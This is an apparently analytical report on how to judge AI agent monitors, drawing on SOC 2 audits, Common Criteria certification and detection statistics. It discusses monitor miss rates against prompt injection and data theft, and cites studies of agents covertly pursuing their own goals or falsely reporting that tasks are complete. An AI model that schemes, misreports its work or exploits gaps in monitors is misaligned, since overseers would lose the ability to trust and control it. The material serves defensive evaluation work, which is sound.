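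*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company Delve produced fake evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for firms that then rubber-stamped them, and told clients they were fully compliant after skipping major requirements. It also alleges that auditors whom Delve presented as American were Indian "certification mills" operating through empty US companies. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that the allegations include identical audit reports for different clients. If this is all true, Delve supplied both the evidence and the verdict on it, and the resulting reports are worthless even as proof that controls exist.

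Delve denies the accusations. According to Inc., the company attributed the similarity between reports to standard industry templates. In a video on 3 April, the founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, covers the reply and describes DeepDelver as a former client of the company.

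Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Several clients, including the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced they were moving to rival platforms. These departures show that people lost confidence in Delve, but they are weak evidence of what it did, because a client has good reason to leave a supplier under suspicion whether or not the suspicion is correct.

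Delve's explanation is plausible for some documents. Two small software companies that use the same cloud host and compliance tool could honestly end up with nearly identical password policies. The explanation is less plausible for an auditor's tests and results, which are supposed to depend on the client. In *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a later Journal of Accountancy article that does not mention Delve, AICPA's Tim Kindem writes that engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures, regardless of the client's particular risks, do not meet professional standards. In the same article, AICPA vice president Carl Mayes says some firms "are leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms".

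Peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects another's work, is the profession's main safeguard against this. Kindem warns that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, may need to compare several engagements, often about five. A boilerplate report can look good until someone compares it with another, so a bank that receives only one report from one vendor could not catch this kind of failure by reading more carefully.

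Firms in the program also have a peer review only every three years, and it covers their accounting and auditing practice in general, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm could therefore pass mainly on the strength of work other than SOC 2. AICPA's staff planned to contact the reviewers of firms with SOC 2 practices, starting in June 2026, to help them choose which engagements to inspect.

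Buyers can at least look up an audit firm's peer review record. Marc Rubbinaccio of Secureframe, which also sells compliance software, collected 24,041 of these records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits, as he describes in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026). Checking the record is a sensible precaution, although a good record doesn't guarantee that every report the firm signs is reliable.

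It would be hard to tell from the number of breaches whether the audits improve security. A company that pays for a SOC 2 audit may already take security more seriously than one that doesn't, so it might have fewer breaches even if the audit prevented none. It may also be better at noticing breaches, which would make it appear to have more.

The research firm IANS points out in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that if a vendor's report turns out to be flawed, some of the legal exposure may fall on the companies that relied on it. Buyers face this risk however the Delve affair ends. A bank that filed Alder's report without reading it would have trouble arguing that it had checked its supplier.

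### What SOC 2 does well

AICPA designed SOC 2 to show customers how a supplier looks after its systems and their data. It was never meant to rank anything, so its failure to rank agent monitors is not a flaw. A monitoring vendor's own security still matters, because if Alder's servers are easy to break into, buying its monitor gives attackers a new way to steal the bank's customer table.

SOC 2 has also saved a great deal of repetitive work. Without a common report, each customer sends its own security questionnaire. If 200 customers each ask 150 questions, the vendor has to answer 30,000, many of them the same question reworded. A single report against common criteria covers most of these questions, with answers that an outside accountant has tested. Customers still send questionnaires, but they can be shorter and more alike.

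Even as evidence about a monitor, a SOC 2 report has some advantages over a bare detection rate, because it identifies the auditor, the dates and the system. Those details cover two of the seven items in a comparable claim and part of a third.

The strongest point in SOC 2's favour is that a Type 2 report can show that a monitor was running. Laboratory tests can't show this, because the tester makes sure the monitor is on before the attacks begin. In real use, a software update may disable it, or an overloaded server may let actions through unchecked. Suppose Birch's monitor catches 98% of harmful actions while it is running but is down 40% of the time, whereas Alder's catches 70% and never goes down. If attacks arrive evenly over time, Birch's catches only about 59% of them, so a buyer who compared only the detection rates would choose the worse monitor. An auditor who checked a year of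 uptime records and the response to every outage could supply the uptime figure, provided that the inspection service was within the audit's scope.

Monitoring also depends on the customer, as it does with Microsoft's optional tool checks. A vendor can keep its service running all year while a particular bank's agents never pass through it. SOC 2 reports list what the auditor has assumed customers do for themselves under the heading "complementary user entity controls". If that list includes connecting each agent to the monitor, the auditor's clean opinion doesn't cover whether the bank has done so, and the bank will have to check its own agents.

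## Thoroughness of checking and strength of protection: the case of Common Criteria

Common Criteria is the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A laboratory tests the product itself, which is closer to what a bank would want to know about a monitor than a SOC 2 audit of how a company runs its systems. Governments rely on Common Criteria when they buy firewalls, routers and operating systems, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an American laboratory, reports in the study *SoK* that an evaluation usually takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

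Many Common Criteria certificates carry a grade from 1 to 7. The grade measures how thoroughly the laboratory checked the vendor's claims, though buyers easily mistake it for a measure of how secure the product is. A product can earn a high grade even if the protection its vendor claims is weak.

### How an evaluation works

Suppose Alder wants a certificate for its monitor. It first chooses which part of the product to submit, known as the target of evaluation. It might submit the gateway that inspects tool calls but not the dashboard. Alder then writes a security target, which sets out the threats, the assumptions about how customers will use the product, and the security requirements it claims to meet. Some kinds of product, such as smartcards and firewalls, have a protection profile, which is a set of requirements for every product of that kind. If one exists for products like Alder's,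 Alder can take its requirements from there.

Functional requirements describe what the product does, for example that it blocks messages to unapproved addresses. Assurance requirements describe how the evaluators will check this, for example by reading the design documents or trying to break in.

Alder chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. Its evaluators set up the product using Alder's instructions, run the tests, look for vulnerabilities and write a technical report. A national certifying body reviews their work and issues the certificate. The public can read the security target and a summary called the certification report, but the laboratory's technical report stays confidential.

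The certificate covers only one version of the product, in one configuration, against the requirements in the security target. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina, who studies certificates at Masaryk University, says that "meets the criteria" means meeting the criteria the vendor claimed. She adds that a single certification document can't show a buyer how the product compares with two others on a shortlist.

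The assumptions matter as much as the requirements. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023) describes a network camera that was certified on the assumption that its local network was safe. According to the certification report, attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to that network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface. Alder could similarly assume that nobody sends hostile emails to its customers' agents.

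### What each level adds

The grades are called evaluation assurance levels, or EALs. The current edition of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven, and each builds on the one below:

| Level | Official name | What it adds | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its specification, reads the user guidance and searches public sources for known weaknesses | Basic |
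| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer supplies a basic design and its own test results, and the laboratory repeats some of the tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Testing covers more of the security functions, and the developer protects the product from tampering during development | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The developer supplies a detailed design and the source code, and the laboratory examines part of the code | Enhanced-basic |
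| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | The developer describes the design in a structured notation and organises the product so that it is easier to analyse | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | The developer builds a mathematical model of some security policies and keeps the design simple and layered | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The developer adds formal specifications of the product and its design, and the laboratory repeats all the developer's tests | High |

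The last column refers to "attack potential", which combines an attacker's time, skill, knowledge and equipment. An attacker with basic potential has limited time, standard equipment and public information. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be affordable for an existing product line. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means that the vendor has added requirements beyond those of the level.

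As the last column shows, evaluators at EAL6 have to attack the product harder than evaluators at EAL2. But they attack only the functions in the security target, under the conditions it assumes, so a level is not a grade for protection. Suppose Alder claims only that nobody can alter its monitor's logs, and earns EAL5, while Birch claims that its monitor stops agents from sending out customer records, and earns EAL2. A bank can be quite confident that Alder's logs are safe from tampering, but Alder's higher level gives it no reason to think the monitor would stop a theft of customer records.

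### Windows 2000 at EAL4

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate, and it promoted the result heavily (Redmond Channel Partner, *Windows and Common Criteria*, 2003). Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, responded with *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, which became the best-known critique of the scheme.

Shapiro objected mainly to the protection profile Microsoft had used, the Controlled Access Protection Profile. It assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covers only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to get past security. It expressly excludes determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. Shapiro therefore advised customers not to connect the computer to the internet, not to run email, and to install software only from developers they trusted completely, although few people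 bought Windows to use it that way.

In Shapiro's view, a higher evaluation level would only have made customers more certain that Windows met a weak set of requirements. To show why a level means nothing by itself, Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could build software that very reliably paints the screen red and get it through an EAL4 evaluation, but it would be useless to that customer.

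Shapiro concedes that the profile Microsoft used was the most complete one then available for operating systems, and that commercial Unix systems did not meet a better one. Microsoft had therefore not passed over a tougher standard profile to get an easy certificate.

Shapiro also complained that EAL4 amounted to paperwork, because the evaluators did not have to examine the software. This doesn't match the current standard, under which evaluators at EAL4 analyse part of the code, test the product and try to break in. But the objection to the profile still holds, because even a perfect check of its requirements would have left out the attackers that most customers faced.

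Readers were to blame for some of the confusion. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) complained that people often overstate what an EAL means, and pointed out that protection profiles were optional and had not caught on as their designers probably expected. But the scheme's own wording added to it. The profile for Windows described the risk in its environment as "moderate". In the mailing-list thread *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) attributed such wording to "grade inflation" by a community that worried about making assurance look impossibly difficult.

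Shapiro did think levels could support a comparison. If two products have been evaluated against the same profile, and the profile's requirements fit the customer's needs, the product with the higher level has the better rating.

### From levels to shared profiles

The American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), went further and stopped accepting evaluations based on EALs in 2013, according to the equipment maker Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*. Vendors now have to show "exact conformance" with an approved profile. Their security target must contain the same requirements as the profile, and they can choose only from the options it permits.

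A vendor may not claim more than the profile requires. If Alder could add five requirements of its own, its certificate and Birch's would no longer cover the same things, and the profile would have no standard tests for the additions. NIAP's profiles also prescribe the tests step by step. For example, to test encrypted connections, the evaluator offers the device one encryption method at a time and compares the methods it accepts with those the vendor claimed.

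NIAP's Policy Letter 12 also requires evaluations to include a product's core functionality, meaning the main purpose for which the vendor markets it, as the testing laboratory atsec explains in *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*. A vendor therefore could not get an agent monitor certified by having its login page evaluated but not its monitoring.

The international arrangement moved in the same direction. According to NIAP, the United States had previously recognised other countries' certificates only up to EAL4. The 2014 revision of the arrangement lowered the general limit to EAL2 and made collaborative protection profiles the main route to wider recognition. International groups of experts develop these profiles, and several national schemes approve them. Exact conformance began in *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), which NIAP edited, and became part of the standard in the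 2022 edition.

According to Patel, exact conformance lets buyers compare products within a category, which EALs do not, but it gives up the EALs' graded depth of evaluation. Many countries still use EALs, so the choice between the two remains open.

Products certified against the same profile can still differ in ways the certificate doesn't show. Patel recalls that testing a network device was easy when the evaluator's computer started the connection and hard when the device had to start it, so the second kind of test tended to be less thorough. The vulnerability check in these evaluations is also modest. Evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses, then test whether an attacker with basic potential could exploit what they find. A product that barely passed receives the same certificate as one that passed easily, so a buyer can infer from exact conformance that two products passed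 the same examination, but not which did better.

### Europe's two levels

The European Union's Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, still grades the depth of checking but reduces the grades to two, "substantial" and "high". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) ties them to the standard's five steps of vulnerability analysis. A certificate at "substantial" covers step 1 or 2, and one at "high" covers step 3, 4 or 5.

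Vendors cannot assess themselves, and they may advertise a certificate only for the part of the product it covers. The label must show both the level and the vulnerability step, next to a code that links to the details. Certificates normally last no more than five years. These rules would deal with several of the problems in the Windows case, at least for buyers who follow the link.

The names of the levels could still mislead people. EAL1 includes a step 1 vulnerability check, which is deep enough for "substantial", although the standard recommends EAL1 for situations where nobody regards the threats as serious. EAL4 includes a step 3 check, which is deep enough for "high". The certifying body must consider whether the level suits the risks of the product's intended use, but vendors may write their own security targets without a protection profile. Two products labelled "high" may therefore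 have met entirely different requirements.

The EUCC has applied since early 2025, and vendors have begun to advertise their results. In July 2026 the network equipment maker H3C (2026) announced a certificate at the "substantial" assurance level for its wireless controllers and access points. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists two amendments to the scheme on its page *EUCC Certification Scheme*. The second, in December 2025, changed the rules for certifying product series and handling changes to certified products. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act, the law on which the EUCC is based. The draft would set a 12-month deadline for developing new certification schemes, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026).

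### Do higher levels go with fewer vulnerabilities?

Thorough checking might still predict security. A vendor that passes a demanding evaluation may well have written better software, and the evaluation may have caught some flaws. Janovsky and colleagues tested this on public records by matching the products from 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates to the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of known flaws. Their program looked for the same vendor, a compatible version number and a similar product name. When two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

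The program found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, and 3,114 vulnerabilities in all. The most common kinds resembled those in open-source software generally. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date, so the laboratory could not have found them by searching the database. The other 41% were already public. Some certified products may have included patches for them, but the documents often don't make this clear. One vendor took three years after certification to issue an update for three flaws that were already public when the certificate was issued.

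The researchers then compared EALs with the number of vulnerabilities that became public while a certificate was valid. The correlation was −0.02, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that products with higher levels always had fewer vulnerabilities. With nearly 3,000 certificates, a useful relation would have shown up. The level was a somewhat better predictor of how severe the vulnerabilities were (−0.28). Some individual assurance requirements were slightly better still, including those for vulnerability analysis (−0.34) and for tracking the product's components and versions (−0.35).

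So products with higher levels had about as many known vulnerabilities as the rest, but theirs tended to be less severe. This is some evidence for thorough checking. As with SOC 2, though, the companies that pay for more checking may already be more careful. Levels also vary with the type of product, and researchers find more flaws in products they study more. Average severity can also be calculated only for products with at least one known vulnerability, which make up less than 7% of the total.

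Janovsky and colleagues had to leave smartcards out of this analysis because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. This is a serious gap, since the highest assurance levels are most common among smartcards and similar chips. The matching also ignored the boundaries of the evaluation, so a flaw in a part that the laboratory never examined counted against the certificate. That is arguably the right way to count for a buyer who assumes that the certificate covers the whole product.

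### Certified chips that researchers broke

The best-known failures come from the group left out of the statistics. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated encryption keys. The flaw let an attacker work out a private key from the matching public key. Estonia's national identity cards used affected chips, and its government learned of the problem shortly before an election with online voting. Janovsky and colleagues' program linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16.

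EUCLEAK, which became public in 2024, affected another Infineon cryptographic library. An attacker with physical access to a device could recover the private key by measuring the device's electromagnetic emissions while it signed something.

These failures differ from the Windows case because nobody had assumed friendly users, and the evaluations of the ROCA chips had covered attackers with high attack potential. The claims were strong and the checking was thorough, but the evaluators still missed the flaw. At any assurance level, evaluators can test only the attacks they think of in the time they have.

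However, a list of broken chips can't show that high assurance levels are useless. There is no public count of the flaws that laboratories found and vendors fixed before certification, and no comparison group of similar chips that went through a lighter evaluation. Chips that guard passports and bank cards also attract unusually skilled researchers. EUCLEAK required physical access, so many owners of affected devices were still well protected against attackers on the internet.

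Agent monitors may fare worse than chips in this respect, because a researcher may need a laboratory to try a new attack on a chip but needs only a well-written email to try a new prompt injection.

### What a profile for agent monitors would contain

When the bank compares Alder with Birch, it can't use a Common Criteria level to tell which monitor stops more thefts. It can use the level to tell which one was better checked for theft only if both vendors made the same claim, so a common profile has to set that claim first.

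Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* lists an American profile for antivirus programs on workstations, published in July 2007 with a required level of EAL2+ and archived in January 2011. Antivirus programs, like monitors, have to recognise harmful things their makers have never seen, so it is at least possible to write a profile for this kind of product.

A workable profile for monitors would have to be narrow. One for gateways that check an email agent's outgoing messages might look like this:

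| Part of the profile | What it would fix |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The gateway, its rules and the model that judges messages, even if another company supplies that model |
| Assumptions | Every outgoing message passes through the gateway, and its administrators are honest, but anyone can send the agent an email |
| Harms | Customer records leave the company because of hidden instructions or the agent's own mistakes, including records that the agent has encoded or split across several messages |
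| Functions | The gateway holds each message until it reaches a decision, records that decision, and blocks all messages if the judging model stops working |
| Performance | The highest permitted miss rate and false positive rate, both measured at the same threshold |
| Tests | How the laboratory produces attacks and ordinary messages, sets up the gateway and counts a success, and how many tries each attacker gets |
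| Published results | The measured rates with their uncertainty, the tested configuration, the laboratory and the date |

The second row may be the most important. If the profile let vendors assume that emails are harmless, it would repeat the mistake of the Windows certificate, and a monitor could pass without being tested against a prompt injection.

Optional features also need a rule, because a vendor could otherwise avoid difficult tests by claiming less. Under Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for QQQQ*, the template for modern profiles, a vendor whose product implements certain listed features must already claim the requirements that go with them. Under a similar rule, a gateway that reads attached images would have to be tested against attacks hidden in images, even if its vendor preferred not to mention them.

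Monitors differ most from routers in the performance row. An evaluator can work through a list of a router's encryption methods. Patel points out that a machine-learning component has no such list, and that it isn't clear what a requirement for a classifier should assert. One possible answer is for the profile to require a gateway to stop at least 95% of the attacks that a stated procedure produces, while blocking at most 1% of ordinary messages. If the laboratory drew 59 attacks at random from that procedure and the gateway stopped them all, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the gateway met the requirement for stopping attacks. This would work only for attacks like the ones in the test, and would not cover a new kind of attack, just as the evaluators' search did not cover ROCA.

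A pass would still not be enough to compare the products. If Alder's true miss rate is 4% and Birch's is 0.4%, both deserve to pass, but out of 1,000 attempted thefts Alder lets through 40 and Birch only four. The profile should therefore require vendors to publish the measured rates, which certificates under exact conformance don't include.

The thoroughness of the check should appear beside the rate of attacks stopped, as a separate measure. Suppose one gateway stops 99% of attacks from a simple script, and another stops 95% of attacks from skilled people who spend a month adapting to it. The second may well be the better product, but a buyer who saw only the rates would choose the first. With only the thoroughness of the tests to go on, the buyer would choose the second even if it had stopped just 40%.

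Vendors, laboratories and buyers would also have to agree on how wide the product class should be. Patel observes that tests for a whole category tend to shift toward what every product in it can do. A profile for "AI agent monitors" would have to suit filters, gateways and tracing tools, so it might require little more than a log. A profile for email gateways can require much more, but if only two of the six products on the bank's shortlist are email gateways, the bank can use the profile to compare only those two.

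## What a detection score means

Suppose a laboratory has run the kind of shared test that the third premise calls for, using the same actions for both vendors' monitors. Alder's detected 95% of the harmful actions and Birch's detected 80%. The bank still can't choose between them, because it doesn't know how many legitimate actions each monitor flagged or how much of the gap could be due to chance.

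### One monitor, many detection rates

Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and act on any score above the threshold. Every threshold produces its own pair of detection rate and false positive rate, so a single percentage is only one point on a curve, which engineers call an ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"). Here are four points from each vendor's curve:

| False positive rate | Alder detects | Birch detects |
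|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 62% | 80% |
| 0.2% | 78% | 84% |
| 1% | 95% | 88% |
| 5% | 98% | 91% |

Alder had set its monitor to the third row and Birch to the first. The usual remedy is to compare both at an agreed false positive rate. Alder scores higher at 1%, by 95% to 88%, but Birch scores higher at 0.05%, by 80% to 62%. Because the ranking depends on the rate chosen, a tester should publish several points on each product's curve.

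Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give an example with three classifiers, each the best at a different limit on false positives. One classifier is better than another at every limit only if its curve is higher everywhere. A buyer can still shorten the list by plotting every candidate's curve and drawing the outer boundary around them. A product whose curve never touches the boundary isn't the best choice, whatever weight the buyer gives each kind of error and however often harm occurs.

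Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code makes the same trade-off with a second check instead of a threshold. The check reduces false positives but raises the miss rate. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on artificial data thefts rises from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Some researchers condense the curve into one number. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors that look for agents covertly pursuing goals of their own. It averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 20%, because at higher rates false alarms would overwhelm human reviewers. A perfect monitor scores 1, random guessing scores 0.1, and the best monitors in the paper scored about 0.86. This average is useful for research, but false positive rates below 1% make up only a twentieth of the range, and a bank whose agents take a million actions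 a day could hardly tolerate higher rates.

Another way to compare detectors is to fix the number of cases sent for human review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) does this for detectors of agents that report success on tasks they have not completed. Simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many of these false reports as the best AI judge.

Without a false positive rate, a detection rate can make a monitor appear to find errors it could not see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted errors into correct runs of a simulated customer support agent and asked an AI judge to spot them. When the judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of four kinds of error that left the reply unchanged. It had no evidence of these errors, and it flagged the original, correct runs at exactly the same rates. When Mohammadi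 told the same model to check each step, it caught all of these errors and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

### Rare harm and many false alarms

Suppose the bank's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Alder's monitor flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate actions and Birch's flags 0.05%. Suppose also that each false alarm takes five minutes of staff time, worth $5.

| Each day | Alder | Birch |
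|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful actions missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 14% |
| Total cost if each miss costs $1,000 | $55,000 | $22,500 |
| Total cost if each miss costs $10,000 | $100,000 | $202,500 |

Most alarms are false because legitimate actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this point in 2000 about systems that detect computer break-ins. It uses the example of a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson argues from research in industrial control rooms that most operators stop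 trusting an alarm once half its warnings are false. By that standard, the bank's staff would soon ignore both monitors.

Checking all of Alder's alarms would take about 105 people working eight-hour days, while Birch's would take six. If the bank had only six reviewers and they picked from Alder's alarms at random, they would reach five or six of the 95 harmful actions.

So neither monitor is simply better, and the bank has to compare them under stated costs. The last two rows of the table apply a formula that Provost and Fawcett use to compare classifiers, here for one day's traffic:

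total cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

Alder's monitor catches 15 more harmful actions than Birch's and raises about 9,500 more false alarms. Alder's is the better choice only if a miss costs at least 633 times as much as a false alarm, which here is about $3,200. At a bank with ten harmful actions a day instead of 100, the break-even point would be about $32,000, so two banks with the same test report could be right to buy different products.

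The cost of a false alarm also depends on the product. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way, so Anthropic says a false alarm leads to a single retry. If a false alarm costs the bank ten cents instead of $5, Alder's monitor is worth having whenever a miss costs more than about $63.

Test sets usually contain far more harm than real traffic. Half of the 7,500 agent runs that Storf and colleagues used for testing were harmful. In a test like that, 99% of Alder's alarms would be real, compared with less than 1% at the bank. The share of alarms that are real can't carry over from such a test to real traffic, though detection and false positive rates can if the cases resemble real ones. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of the bank's actions.

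There is little public data on how rare harm is. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, set off alerts of moderate severity. Many of these were deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately. Neither figure covers harm that both the monitor and the employees missed.

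A false positive rate also needs a clear denominator. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's monitor, Auto-review, handles a typical 10,000 agent actions. The agent takes 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no permission. Auto-review checks the other 720 and denies seven, which is about 1% of the actions it reviews, or 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI publishes approval rates on both bases, but a vendor that wanted its monitor to look unobtrusive could quote only the rate for all actions.

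### How many cases a test needs

Suppose Alder's monitor catches all 300 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of catching them all (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). The tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Medical researchers use the same reasoning when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. They call it the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a drug is safe. To show with the same confidence that its miss rate is no higher than about 0.1%, Alder's monitor would have to catch 3,000 attacks in a row.

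Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty when a monitor misses some cases. Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate for cases of that kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Comparing two good monitors takes more cases still. Suppose the true detection rates are 95% and 97%, and the laboratory wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If each product faces its own independent set of cases, the standard formula gives the number needed per product:

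(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,500

The 1.96 sets the confidence at 95% and the 0.84 sets the chance of success at 80%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing AI evaluations, automates this calculation. The laboratory would need about 4,700 cases per product to tell 99% from 99.5%, so vendors that advertise rates in this range need very large tests to show that one product is better than another.

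Testing both products on the same cases takes fewer cases than giving each product its own set. Some attacks are hard for every monitor, and one of two separate sets may contain more of them by chance. With shared cases, the laboratory can count only the attacks that one monitor caught and the other missed. If the two monitors mostly miss the same attacks, about 600 shared cases could be enough. In a typical test of that size, the weaker monitor would miss 15 attacks that the stronger one caught, and the stronger one would miss three that the weaker one caught. If they were equally good, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

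Testing two monitors on the same cases makes the comparison between them more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this gain "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that it can reveal differences several times smaller. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers is an example, with people in place of a second monitor. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed, a gap too large to be luck. Separate trials by separate vendors can't produce this evidence, because nobody knows how each product would have done on the other's cases.

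### When 3,000 prompts are worth 59

All these figures assume independent cases. Suppose the laboratory writes 30 attack templates and fills each one with 100 different names, file types and email addresses. It now has 3,000 prompts, but if Alder's monitor recognises one version of a template, it will probably recognise most of the others. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent cases that would give the same precision, is

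N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of prompts, m is the number per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 prompts are worth 3,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 59 independent cases.

| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | Highest plausible miss rate if the monitor misses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
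| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

A tester who sees no misses has to estimate the correlation from other tests, because it can't be estimated from results that are all the same. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar correlation between repeated runs of the same agent on the same task and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on one set of tasks. Different versions of a template are less alike than exact repeats, so a correlation of 0.5 may be somewhat pessimistic for templates.

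The problem is common across AI testing. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty from sampling, was three times as large after allowing for the grouping, so the questions gave only as much information as about a ninth as many independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Some testers disclose the grouping. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether guardrails respect users' permissions, states that its 160 test inputs come from 40 scenarios and do not count as 160 independent ones.

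Repeated attempts at the same scenario may not be independent. In the Trajectory Labs test, 720 attacks on auto mode, ten at each of 72 scenarios, all failed. If the attempts were independent, this result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%. If all ten attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, the limit would be about 4%. The actual limit is probably between the two.

Tests still need to be repeated, because an agent may behave differently each time. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software tasks. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's score on the whole set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. It varied even when the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words. A monitor's score will also vary somewhat when it is tested with live agents,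 because an agent that takes a different route gives the monitor different actions to judge.

For a fixed number of runs, testing new cases usually gives a more precise score than repeating the same ones. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each, although both take 400 runs.

### Disputed labels

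A tester also has to decide which actions were harmful, and people disagree about this. If 2% of the actions the tester marks as harmful are really harmless, a perfect monitor will score only 98%.

OpenAI's results show how much a detection score can depend on the labels. Auto-review caught 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, according to a footnote. Trębacz and colleagues write that the monitor allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it. The researchers may well be right, which would mean some of the labels were wrong. But if a vendor reviews only the cases where its monitor disagreed with the label, corrections can only improve the score. It would be safer for two people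 to label every case before seeing the monitor's decisions, and for the tester to publish how often the two agreed.

False positives have the same problem. In OpenAI's measurements, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials rather than false positives, because users can approve dangerous actions. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

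A monitor sometimes gives no answer to label. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, a guardrail called PolicyGuard gave no valid verdict on 67 of the 160 inputs. The researchers kept these inputs in the total. Without them, the score would have described only the 93 inputs on which PolicyGuard gave a valid verdict.

### Reading a published test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a good paper to practise on because it reports both error rates and their uncertainty. In its experiment, a coding agent received 128 requests, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when other people's similarly named jobs were close by. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 harmful actions, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 19.8%.

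Ji and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for the miss rate. They treated each request as a unit because one request can lead to several similar actions. But all 128 requests belong to four families of task, and 78 of the 115 misses come from one family, deleting old stored files. Without that family, the miss rate would be 64%. The interval therefore applies to further requests from the same four families, and a fifth family could have a very different miss rate.

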